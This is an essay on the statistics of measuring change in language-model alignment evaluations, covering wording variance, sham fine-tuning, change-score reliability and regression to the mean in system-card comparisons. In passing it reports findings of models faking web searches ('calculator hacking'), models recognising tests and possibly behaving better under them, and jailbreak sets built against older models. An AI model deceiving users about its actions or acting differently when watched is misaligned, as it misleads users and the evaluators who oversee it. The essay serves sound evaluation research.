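A model may pass a prompt and fail a paraphrase of it. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose treating a prompt's wording as a random draw from all the versions with the same meaning, which can differ in their instructions, answer labels, spacing and any worked examples. They tested five leading models on three benchmarks and found that the models' scores across wordings often overlapped, so the choice of wording could change which model ranked first.

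Their recipe for choosing the number of wordings is to run a reference model on 100 versions of the test, then find the smallest size at which a random subset's average and variance nearly always fall within 0.01 of the values for all 100. The answer depended on both the model and the benchmark. A small Llama model did give a safe upper limit for a larger one, so the first step can take less compute. The recipe makes subsets look more accurate than they are, because each subset is drawn from the same 100 versions it is compared with. A subset of 50, for example, contains half of them. By the usual formula for sampling without replacement, when the recipe gives an answer of 50, about 100 wordings are actually needed.

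Before-and-after comparisons need fewer wordings than this suggests. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on a branch of psychometrics called generalizability theory, separates errors that shift all scores alike from errors that change how the scores compare. If a wording lowers every checkpoint's score by 5 points, that effect cancels out of the change score. The choice of wordings can still affect the change score if the intervention works better with some wordings than with others, for example because the training examples all began with "What do you think of my".

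Suppose the effect on flattery varies between templates with a standard deviation of 3 points, and all 400 prompts share one template. The margin for this checkpoint is then 6.1 points instead of 1.5. Using five templates reduces it to 3.0 without extra generations, because the team can replace ten answers to one wording with two answers to each of five wordings.

Wording does not matter this much on every test. Messing found that wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in average scores on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and that accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A small pilot can show how much wording matters on a given test.

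### A second baseline

Teams often want to focus on prompts that the original model fails. To avoid regression to the mean, they can use the first baseline only to choose the prompts, then sample new responses to those prompts from the original checkpoint and measure the change from this second baseline.

Suppose the team keeps every prompt on which the model gave a flattering answer at least five times out of ten. About 65 of the 400 prompts qualify, with an average observed flattery rate of 65% and an average true rate of 56%. Measured against this first baseline, an intervention that does nothing will seem to reduce flattery by 9 points on average. The team can avoid this bias by sampling ten new answers to each chosen prompt before the intervention and using those as the baseline, which requires only about 650 generations. The result applies only to the chosen prompts, so the team should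 also test some of the others to see whether the intervention created flattery there.

Cross-fitting makes fuller use of the data. The team uses the first five baseline answers to choose prompts and the other five to score them, then swaps the halves and averages the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions a cross-fit filter that limits the influence of noisy cases in one group of tests.

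A second baseline measurement corrects for luck but not for prompts that really are harder for the old model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), two older models refused fewer harmful requests than the new one in a test of resistance to manipulation. OpenAI says this was expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Measuring the older models again would confirm their low scores. A fair comparison would need prompts not tailored to either model.

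### Running the old model beside the new one

Old scores go out of date even if the old model's weights stay the same, because servers, judges and test software change. OpenAI's recent system cards therefore compare each new model with current versions of the older ones and warn that the figures may differ from those published at launch. Running both checkpoints together, on the same prompts with the same judge, removes from the comparison any error that affects both equally.

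OpenAI has applied this idea using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations from users who allow such use, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then labelled the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, resampling predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with 7 times for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

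The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The sample had about 700,000 real conversations, so a gap of that size can't be due to chance.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. The model and the conversations were the same, so the rates should have matched, and any gap beyond sampling noise had to come from the instrument. This gap accounted for most of the largest forecasting errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the live system's. They have since fixed this difference.

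The same check is possible before a release, using the old model. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.2, resampled | GPT-5.4, resampled | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 14.3 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 26.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Comparing GPT-5.4's resampled harassment rate with GPT-5.2's real one would have shown an apparent fall of a third. Comparing the two resampled rates shows almost no change, which is much closer to the small rise that actually occurred. The team could have seen from the gap between the first two columns that its instrument was missing harassment.

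Using the same conversations for both models also matters, because the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to its system prompts may explain part of this.

Later system cards resample both models. On 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Both models were given the same tasks, so McNemar's test applies. The p-value is about 0.0002 even in the least favourable case, where no task was flagged for both models.

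Outsiders cannot access private conversations, but they can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of conversations that users donated in 2023 and 2024. The estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average, and by far more for behaviour that involves tools. They are accurate enough to identify common failures, but too crude to measure a modest improvement.

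### Sham fine-tuning

Sham fine-tuning isolates the effect of the intervention's active content only if it uses the same number of examples, example format and training settings as the intervention. Choosing what to replace the active content with is the difficult part.

*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of whether small coding models can learn to repair their own mistakes, uses a placebo that keeps the whole framework of the training material but removes the information about errors or attaches it to the wrong task. A team trying to reduce flattery could keep its honest critiques of poems and attach each one to a different poem. This placebo would show whether the critiques need to fit the poems, but not whether a critical tone reduces flattery, since both models would learn that tone. Testing the effect of tone would require a placebo with neutral replies, perhaps written by the original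 model.

The choice of control can greatly affect the result. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model trained to answer a questionnaire like a depressed person chose the depressed option with a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.13 for a "healthy" model and 0.32 for one trained to answer at random. The effect is therefore 0.75 or 0.56, depending on the control. Neither figure is simply the right one, because a model trained on random answers has learned to pick some depressed options.

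*Existential Indifference* (2026), a largely speculative paper, has a useful three-way design. It compares an original Llama model, a version fine-tuned on one set of AI self-descriptions, and a control fine-tuned on another set, to test whether any 500 such texts would have the same effect. On the two clearest measures, the control stayed within about 0.02 of the original. But in a count of phrases about the model's own continuation, the control scored higher than both other models. A team that compared only the two fine-tuned models would have credited the treatment with a difference that came partly from the control, so the comparison should include the original model.

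Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards for its answers, so scrambling the texts isn't enough. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, adapted the yoked control from psychology. Two copies of a model start with identical weights and receive identical rewards, but only one copy's rewards depend on what it answers. In every pair, the copy whose answers affected its rewards later learned a new task faster. Comparing a trained copy with the untrained model could not have shown whether this effect came from controlling the rewards or just from receiving them.

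The result of a sham run also varies by chance. In the flattery test, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one intervention run and one sham run has a margin of error of 5.7 points. Five runs of each reduce it to 2.6 points. Using the same seed and order of examples in each pair may cancel some of this variation, but the team would have to check this in its own data.

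### Several training runs and successive checkpoints

These margins assume that the team knows the run-to-run standard deviation, but in practice the team has to estimate it, and five runs give only a rough figure. If those runs show a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 1.2 to 5.7 points. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96, which widens the margin for the five-run study from 2.1 to 3.0 points. This is slightly too cautious because the team knows the noise in the baseline much more precisely, and a more exact calculation gives a margin of about 2.5 points. With two runs the multiplier is 12.7, so two runs can show that a method is unstable but are too few to estimate how unstable it is.

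Generation noise is much easier to estimate. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each and estimated the noise first from the spread of the five overall scores, then from the spread of answers within each question. The first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second. The within-question method works because every generation makes its own random draws. But a training seed can shift results on many prompts together, so 400 prompts from one run still give only one observation of the seed's effect. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, question-level tests showed significant differences more often than expected by chance on one benchmark and less often on another, so a team can't assume that run variance is negligible.

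Saved checkpoints from one training run provide repetition with less compute. Wang compared two coding models, trained from the same starting point, on 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors. After averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints, it was 3.5. The noise from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the generation noise. With those proportions, five independent repetitions would raise the difference from 1.7 to about 3.6 standard errors, so reduced generation noise explains nearly all of the gain.

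The five checkpoints share a seed and a training history, so averaging them does not reduce the variance between training runs. The average may also differ from the result for the one checkpoint that users get. If flattery is still falling across the five checkpoints, the average will understate the final improvement.

### Cost, and the errors that remain

With five intervention runs, five sham runs and one baseline, the flattery test requires ten rounds of training, 44,000 generations at ten per prompt, and 44,000 calls to the judge. A university group could manage this with a small model. No company is likely to train its flagship model five times to measure a margin of error, so claims about methods at that scale will usually be based on smaller models or on repeating only the last stage of training.

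Fewer repetitions can provide much of the same precision. Cutting the generations per prompt after each run from ten to two reduces the number of later generations from 40,000 to 8,000, but widens the margin for the comparison with the sham only from 2.6 to 2.9 points. For the AILuminate benchmark, Messing projected that three wordings and three judges, with no repeated calls, would halve the standard error at nine times the original cost. A full design with eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out which source of variation is worth paying to reduce.

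Teams should also check that each repetition produces a new reply. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked language-model judges to score the same answers three times and at first received identical replies in 99.8% of cases, because the service was returning stored copies. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent. Fewer than a quarter of the 628 papers Anand checked state whether the researchers ran their evaluation more than once.

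The main objection to this approach is that repetition averages out only what varies between repetitions. If a judge scores bluntness as honesty, generating more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove that bias. Part of a judge's bias cancels when the before and after scores are compared, but fine-tuning may change the style of answers in a way that one judge scores higher and another doesn't. The term for this disagreement in Anand's formula shrinks with more judges but not with more prompts. On a scale from 0 to 5, a single judge with unlimited prompts could not reliably separate systems less than 0.4 to 1.1 points apart, depending on the benchmark, whereas the median improvement in a sample of published papers was 0.28. Those limits may be too high for two checkpoints of one model, because they come from a varied set of systems and a panel that included a deliberately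 weak judge.

Evaluators can address this by varying whatever might be wrong. Using several judges or several wordings makes a constant error show up as disagreement. Changing the task can help even more. When Anand's judges compared two answers directly instead of scoring each alone, their disagreement almost vanished. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, but showing each pair in both orders balances out this new bias.

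Some errors affect every version of a test that a team can build. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra might therefore have behaved better partly because it recognised tests more often. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That result is reassuring about written awareness, but if Astra also recognises tests without mentioning it, increasing the number of tasks beyond 54,000 would not reduce the resulting bias.

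## Whether change scores are reliable enough to use

Psychologists and education researchers have argued for more than fifty years about whether to use change scores. In the best-known attack, *How We Should Measure "Change"*, Cronbach and Furby (1970) concluded that researchers with questions about gains "would ordinarily be better advised to frame their questions in other ways". They mainly objected that a change score contains the baseline's random error with its sign reversed, so a student who was unlucky on the first test will seem to have learned more than one who was lucky.

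For most purposes, Cronbach and Furby recommended alternatives to change scores. To compare treatments, they advised analysing the later scores, with ANCOVA if assignment was random. To learn what kind of person gains most, they advised relating the later scores to the baseline and other characteristics. But when a single group takes a test before and after a treatment, they considered the difference between the two averages the best available estimate of the average change. That difference is the main figure in most alignment evaluations, so the dispute over change scores for individual people or prompts does not apply to it.

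### How two good scores can give a poor difference

Let *r1* and *r2* be the reliabilities of the scores before and after, and *r12* the correlation between them. Suppose the scores have the same variance in both rounds, which we can set to 1, and the noise in one round is independent of the noise in the other. The variance of the change scores is then 2 − 2*r12*. Noise contributes 1 − *r1* from the first round and 1 − *r2* from the second, and the remainder, *r1* + *r2* − 2*r12*, comes from true changes. Therefore:

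reliability of a change score = (*r1* + *r2* − 2*r12*) / (2 − 2*r12*)

Suppose fine-tuning raises the true failure rate on some flattery prompts and lowers it on others. The true rates have the same spread before and after, and their correlation is 0.9. With ten generations per prompt, the scores from each round have a reliability of 0.80, and noise reduces the observed correlation to 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. The reliability of the change scores is then (1.60 − 1.44)/(2 − 1.44), or 0.29.

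| Generations per prompt (*K*) | Reliability of one round's scores | Reliability of the change scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Scores within each round vary mostly because some prompts draw far more flattery than others. Subtracting one round from the other removes most of that variation, since it is present in both, but the noise from the two rounds adds up. With ten generations per prompt, true differences between prompts have four times the variance of the noise in a single round, while true differences in how much prompts changed have less than half the variance of the noise in the change scores. In this example, the reliability of a change score is *K*/(*K* + 25), compared with *K*/(*K* + 2.5) for one round, so change scores need ten times as many generations to be equally reliable.

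Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, point out that when both rounds are equally reliable, the difference between them is least reliable if their variances are also equal. They argue that real treatments often change the spread of scores, so textbooks that assume equal variances understate the reliability of change scores.

An alignment intervention could easily do this. If fine-tuning eliminated nine tenths of the flattery on every prompt, the rates afterwards would cluster near zero, and the change scores would have a reliability of 0.74 with ten generations. But each change score would be little more than the baseline rate with a minus sign, so the ranking, though dependable, would mostly show which prompts drew the most flattery before fine-tuning.

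### Precise averages from unreliable changes

David Rogosa and John Willett published the best-known defence of difference scores in 1983. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* describes it as a short paper that used algebra and a worked example to dispute the "myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. Their reliability depends on how much true changes vary between people. If everyone changes by nearly the same amount, reliability will be low even with an excellent test, because there are hardly any differences to detect.

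Suppose fine-tuning cuts each prompt's true failure rate in the flattery test by a quarter. With ten generations per prompt, the reliability of the change scores is only 0.12. But the average failure rate falls by 5 points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.5 points, so the evidence that the model improved is very strong.

Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains why reliability and precision can diverge. Reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to noise, while the precision of an average depends on their sum. In the earlier example, where the true rates had a correlation of 0.9, the change scores were more than twice as reliable, at 0.29. But the margin for the average change was wider, at 1.8 points, because real differences between prompts add to the uncertainty about the average.

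Noise still matters. *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, a 1989 reply to similar arguments, objects that the reliability of the two original scores directly affects the power to detect a change. That is correct when reliability improves because noise falls. Going from one generation to ten raises the reliability of each round and narrows the margin for the quarter cut from 4.6 points to 1.5. But a team could also raise reliability by adding prompts with more extreme failure rates, which would not necessarily make the average change more precise.

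Many psychology tasks produce strong average effects but measure differences between individuals unreliably. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave students seven well-established laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one task, students pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows around it. They were slower when the surrounding arrows pointed the other way, and the task is usually scored by this extra time. In the first group of students, response times on the two kinds of trial had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between the two times had a reliability of only 0.40.

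The difference was more precise than its components, with a standard error of 15 milliseconds compared with 24 and 32. It was less reliable because the students differed little in how much the arrows slowed them. In another task, students responded to large letters made up of small ones. They were consistently faster with the large letters, but the estimated reliability of this advantage was zero.

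Hedge and colleagues suggest that psychologists have favoured tasks that affect everyone similarly, because such tasks produce clear average effects in small studies. But these tasks are badly suited to finding out how people differ. Alignment researchers face the same conflict. An ideal intervention would work about equally well on every prompt, which would leave little true variation in change to study.

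Redesigning a task can be an alternative to adding repetitions. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that redesigned versions of some of these tasks gave reliable individual differences in under 100 trials each, compared with the 720 trials Hedge and colleagues used in the arrow task.

### Ranking prompts and looking for patterns

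Low reliability is a serious problem when listing the prompts that improved most. When the two rounds have equal variances and reliabilities, the best linear estimate of a prompt's true change is the average change plus the reliability of the change scores times the difference between the prompt's observed change and that average. In the example with a correlation of 0.9 and ten generations per prompt, if the average change is zero, a prompt whose observed failure rate fell by 40 points has probably improved by only about 11. With one generation per prompt, even a change from fail to pass, which is a fall of 100 points, suggests a true improvement of only about 4.

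Lists of changed items are hard to interpret without a control. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) studied how answers to individual test questions change when software rewrites a model's instructions. On a test about hearsay evidence in law, 13 to 17 answers (27% to 35% of the test) changed between right and wrong, while the total number of right answers changed by only one. Some of these changes may have been noise, and running the original instructions twice would show how many.

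Researchers may also want to know what kinds of prompts changed, for example whether flattery fell more on long prompts than on short ones. Noise weakens such correlations according to a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the change × reliability of the feature)

If the true change in the same example has a correlation of 0.5 with prompt length, which a program can count exactly, the observed correlation will be about 0.10 with one generation per prompt, 0.27 with ten and 0.39 with forty. Without noise, 29 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, but with noise the same chance requires about 810 prompts with one generation each, 110 with ten or 50 with forty. A test with 400 prompts and one generation each could therefore easily miss a correlation this strong.

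This makes it risky to treat a correlation near zero as evidence that a feature doesn't matter. *Do LLMs Align with My Task?* (2025) fine-tuned models to turn ordinary questions into database queries and tested whether a measure of the training data could predict the percentage change in accuracy. The correlation was 0.62 for CodeLlama models and 0.54 for Qwen-2 models, but only 0.03 for Qwen2.5-Coder models. The paper attributes the last result to a lack of room for improvement, since those models' accuracy changed by less than 1%.

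That explanation is plausible, but with changes so small, noise could also have hidden a real relationship. The reported p-value implies only about nine data points, so the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.03 runs from about −0.65 to 0.68, which includes the values for both other groups. The results therefore do not show that the measure works for some models and fails for others.

For features such as prompt length, raw change scores have one advantage over the alternative that Cronbach and Furby recommended. If the model hasn't changed, their expected correlation with any feature recorded independently of the answers is zero, however noisy the answers are. Adjusting for a noisy baseline can create a false relationship, as it did for the writing prompts in the Lord's paradox example. Simulations in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* confirm that, after this adjustment,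 a feature associated with people's true level can seem to predict change when none has occurred. Change scores may still miss a real relationship between a feature and change.

### The false correlation between baseline and change

The baseline itself is the exception, because it is part of the change score. Suppose nothing has changed, the scores have the same variance in both rounds, and *r* is their reliability, which is also the correlation between rounds. With the variance set to 1, the covariance between the baseline and the change score is *r* − 1. The standard deviation of the change scores is √(2 − 2*r*). Dividing the first by the second gives:

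correlation between baseline and change = −√((1 − *r*)/2)

If the intervention in the flattery test has no effect, the correlation between a prompt's baseline score and its change is still −0.60 with one generation per prompt, −0.32 with ten and −0.17 with forty. With 400 prompts, even −0.17 would usually be statistically significant. A team could therefore report that an ineffective intervention worked best on the prompts that scored worst at baseline.

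Medical researchers have made this mistake in trials of blood-pressure drugs. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials in which patients with the highest initial readings seemed to benefit most, but the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

If scores from the two rounds are uncorrelated but have the same variance, the correlation between baseline and change is −0.71. This matters for *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026), which compared models' representations of words with human ratings of their sensory and motor qualities. Across words, scores before and after fine-tuning had almost no correlation, or a slightly negative one. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may have made the largest corrections to the words the original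 model represented worst.

Those words probably did improve most, but a random reshuffling of the scores would produce the same pattern, because the worst words in a ranking have the most room to rise and the best have the most room to fall. To show that fine-tuning targeted the worst words, the study would need further evidence, such as a smaller improvement in those words in a control model fine-tuned on unrelated material.

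### Oldham's remedy and its limits

In 1962 the statistician P. D. Oldham proposed correlating the change with the average of the two scores instead of with the baseline. The covariance between the change and the sum of the scores is the variance after minus the variance before. If the model hasn't changed, the two variances are equal and the expected correlation is zero, however noisy the scores are. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) explain in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* that the method actually tests whether the spread of scores has changed.

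A change in spread can have several causes. If fine-tuning raises some failure rates and lowers others at random, the spread tends to grow, and under Oldham's method, prompts with high failure rates will appear to have got worse. Chiolero and colleagues also note that the method estimates how change relates to the midpoint between the rounds, which may differ from how it relates to the baseline. In most of their simulations, the method did not recover the correct correlation.

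With one pass/fail generation per prompt, Oldham's method is useless for this purpose. The variance of such scores depends only on the average failure rate (it equals the rate times one minus the rate), so it contains no information about how individual prompts changed. If the average falls from 20% to 15%, the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.13, and the method will indicate that high-flattery prompts improved most, regardless of which prompts improved.

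Limits on the scale can also make the results of Oldham's method misleading. Stroke researchers had reported that most patients recover about 70% of the function they lose, based partly on very strong correlations between initial scores and recovery. In *Recovery after stroke*, Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) simulated patients who all improved by 33 points on a 66-point scale, with scores capped at 66. The cap alone produced a correlation of −0.90 between baseline and change, with no measurement noise. Goldsmith and colleagues defend the 70% rule on other evidence, but agree that Oldham's method can't be used to determine whether such a limit caused the change in the spread of scores.

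Language-model researchers can use one set of baseline generations to calculate the change and a separate set to measure the starting level. The two measurements then share no noise, so the expected correlation between them is zero if the model is unchanged. Noise in the separate baseline will make any real relationship look weaker than it is.

A method by the statistician Blomqvist corrects for that as well. It starts with the slope from a regression of the change on the baseline:

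corrected slope = (observed slope + *q*) / (1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of the baseline variance due to noise

In the flattery test with ten generations per prompt, *q* is 0.2. If fine-tuning cuts every true rate by a quarter, the observed slope is −0.40, which exaggerates how much more the high-flattery prompts improved. The correction gives (−0.40 + 0.2)/0.8 = −0.25, the true slope. For an unchanged model, the observed slope is −0.2 and the corrected slope is zero.

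Chiolero and colleagues found that this method worked well in their simulations when they knew the amount of noise accurately. Doctors often have to take that estimate from earlier studies. With a language model, researchers can estimate the noise by generating several responses to the same prompts.

### Correlating one change with another

A team may want to know which behaviours changed together. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that fine-tuning raised the average score an AI judge gave GPT-OSS-20B for concerning behaviour, and tried to identify which specific behaviours rose with that score. It compared 13 fine-tuned versions with the original model in the same 100 test scenarios, which gave 1,300 pairs of changes.

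Random variation between runs can make changes in deception and concern correlate even without fine-tuning. If the model happens to be more deceptive in one run of a scenario than in another, the judge will probably also rate that run as more concerning. The judge also scores deception and concern from the same transcript, so a single misreading can affect both. To separate these effects from those of fine-tuning, researchers could run the original model through the scenarios a second time and repeat the regression on the differences between its two runs.

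All 13 versions also share one original run per scenario, so if that run was unusually well behaved by chance, all 13 will seem to have got worse. When there are no true changes and every run is equally noisy, any two versions' change scores in a scenario correlate at 0.5. A regression that treated the 1,300 pairs as independent would give standard errors about half as large as they should be. Clustering the standard errors by scenario would correct this.

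*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on a new task in 34 different ways and found that the resulting losses in older abilities were highly correlated. None of these baseline problems affects that result, because every version started from the same model. Each ability therefore has the same baseline score in all 34 versions, so the correlations between losses are identical to those between final scores.

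## How choosing prompts by their failures creates false improvement

A fall in the average failure rate measures improvement fairly only if researchers chose the prompts without regard to how either model answered them. Safety teams often collect the prompts a model failed, because they learn little from those it already handles well, then train a new version and test it on the same prompts. Some of the improvement they see would have appeared without any training.

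### Tall parents and high blood pressure

In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, Francis Galton (1886) compared the heights of 930 adult children with the average height of their parents, after scaling up the women's heights by 8%. When the parents averaged 3 inches above the norm, their children averaged only about 2 inches above it. Galton attributed this to heredity, reasoning that children also inherit from more distant ancestors, who are closer to average.

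But the same data showed the same pattern in reverse. Men who were 3 inches above average had parents who averaged only about 1 inch above it. (The fraction is smaller because the average of two parents varies less than one person's height.) Children can't dilute their parents, so ancestry can't be the general explanation. Regression to the mean appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated and someone picks out the cases that are extreme on one of them. If both measurements have the same average and spread and the relationship is linear, then:

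expected second score = average + correlation × (first score − average)

Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, simulated two blood-pressure readings for each of 1,000 people. The average was about 90 both times, and the correlation between readings was just under 0.8. Doctors would normally follow up only the people with high readings, here the 285 who scored 95 or more. Their average fell by more than 2 points by the second reading, although nobody had been treated. In the full group, other people's readings rose from normal to high and balanced this fall, but a doctor who retested only the 285 would not see those increases.

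The book *A Primer on Regression Artifacts* (Campbell and Kenny, 1999) covers the selection of extreme groups, along with matching, statistical adjustment and change scores. A web article, *Measurement Error, Regression to the Mean, and Group Differences*, reproduces its table of 19 clinical trials in which some patients with depression received no treatment. These patients improved in 14 of the trials, and their average improvement across all 19 was 0.35 standard deviations. Some of them really did recover, since people tend to seek help when they feel worst. An unchanged checkpoint cannot recover in this way, so when it scores higher on a second test under the same conditions, the whole gain comes from noise and selection.

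### The programme that seemed to keep patients out of hospital

The Camden Coalition in New Jersey ran a programme for patients who kept returning to hospital. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home after discharge, took them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. Other cities copied the programme with federal money. The evidence for it was one before-and-after analysis of spending on 36 patients and one study that compared 149 patients with similar people outside the programme.

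In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. To qualify, patients had to be in hospital and to have had at least one other admission in the previous six months, so the baseline admission rate was 100%. In the six months after discharge, 62.3% of the programme's patients returned to hospital, an apparent improvement of 38 percentage points, but so did 61.7% of the control group. After adjustment, the readmission rate was 0.8 points higher in the programme group than in the control group (95% confidence interval −6.0 to 7.6).

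The patients' earlier records help explain the fall, because they show that the programme recruited patients when their admissions were at a peak. The patients averaged 1.75 admissions in the six months before they enrolled, up from 0.74 in the six months before that.

The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. A reanalysis by Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, found that patients who took part more had lower readmission rates after 30 and 90 days. But a benefit as large as the before-and-after comparison suggested is far outside the trial's interval.

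Researchers can still study extreme cases if they keep an equally extreme control group. *Did a high-profile program really slash hospital spending?* (Finkelstein, 2020) describes a trial of warning letters to doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of an antipsychotic drug. The letters cut overprescribing by 11% compared with doctors from the same group who received only the usual contact.

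### Luck and real weaknesses

Suppose the old model in the flattery test answers each of the 400 prompts once. It fails about 80, and the team keeps those 80 as its new test. The old model's observed failure rate on them is 100%, as in Camden. What would happen if the team tested the same model on those prompts again?

A prompt with a true failure rate of *p* has a probability *p* of entering the new test, so prompts with high rates are over-represented. The average true rate among the chosen prompts is:

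average of *p*² / average of *p* = (0.0457 + 0.2²) / 0.2 = 42.9%

The average of *p*² is the variance of *p* plus the square of its mean. An unchanged model would therefore seem to improve by 57 points. Many of the 80 prompts were selected because of one unlucky answer.

Now suppose the team tests a different model that is no better. Its overall failure rate is also 20% and its true rates have the same spread, but they have a correlation of 0.6 with the old model's rates, because each model has its own weak spots. On the 80 chosen prompts, its average true rate is:

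0.2 + 0.6 × 0.0457 / 0.2 = 33.7%

A careful team would run the old model again and compare 42.9% with 33.7%, not 100% with 33.7%. This second baseline removes the effect of luck, but the new model still seems 9 points better. The gap remains because the test contains prompts that really are harder than average for the old model, while the team left out many that are hard for the new one. On the 320 prompts left out, the old model fails 14.3% of the time and the new one 16.6%, so the two are equal over all 400.

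Galton's reversal also applies here. If the team had instead collected prompts that the new model had failed, the old model would have scored 9 points higher than the new one.

More careful selection makes the problem of real weaknesses worse. The table assumes a linear relationship between the two models' true rates.

| How the team picks prompts | Old model when picked | Old model run again | Different model, equally good overall | False gain from luck | False gain from real weaknesses |
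|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed once out of once | 100% | 43% | 34% | 57 points | 9 points |
| Failed at least 5 times out of 10 | 65% | 56% | 42% | 9 points | 14 points |
| True rate above 50% (unlimited generations) | 66% | 66% | 47% | none | 18 points |

With more generations, the team can more reliably find prompts that are truly hard for the old model, and any different model has an advantage on these. Rerunning the old model can't reveal this advantage, because its score on those prompts is accurate.

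### Three tests in OpenAI's system cards

The same selection occurs in OpenAI's system cards. The April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reports results on difficult conversations, which OpenAI based on situations where its models at the time were "not yet giving ideal responses". The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes its version of the test in the same words. Both cards include the caveat that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic". This caveat covers the level of the scores but not the comparison between old and new models, which is the main use of these results and which selection can also distort.

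The factual-accuracy test in both cards uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for errors. OpenAI again warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Each conversation was selected for one bad answer, as in the first row of the table above. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per response. In the flattery test, real weaknesses alone produce a false fall of about a fifth, from 42.9% to 33.7%, so a 3% fall in responses containing an error is too small to count as evidence of progress.

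When evaluating Astra, OpenAI also counted how often a model repeats the specific error a user had flagged. Every flagged answer contains an error, so the model that wrote those answers starts at a rate of 100% and would probably score lower if it simply answered again. Astra repeated these errors significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. How much of that difference is a real improvement depends partly on how many of the flagged answers came from Sol or very similar models.

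Selection is most deliberate in the fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI had other models write these prompts to defeat past GPT models, and it does apply the caveat to this comparison. An attacker searching for prompts that break one model will find some that exploit that model's peculiarities and may not work on its successor.

### How much of the improvement is real

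The size of the bias in these cards is unknown. To estimate it, a reader would need to know which models supplied the failures, how many answers each selection used, and how closely the models' true failure rates agree on ordinary prompts.

The size of the bias depends on which models were the source of the failures. In the test of difficult conversations, OpenAI describes them only as "our existing models." If the failures came from a much older model, the prompts were not chosen for the failures of either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and the comparison between them may be nearly fair. A smaller bias would remain if one of them resembled the source more closely than the other did. In the flattery test, an equally good model would fail on 38% of the prompts if its correlation with the source were 0.8, and on 34% if it were 0.6. The oldest model in the GPT-5.5 table, GPT-5.1, scored lowest in seven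 of the nine categories. Either steady progress or a test built around GPT-5.1's failures would produce that pattern.

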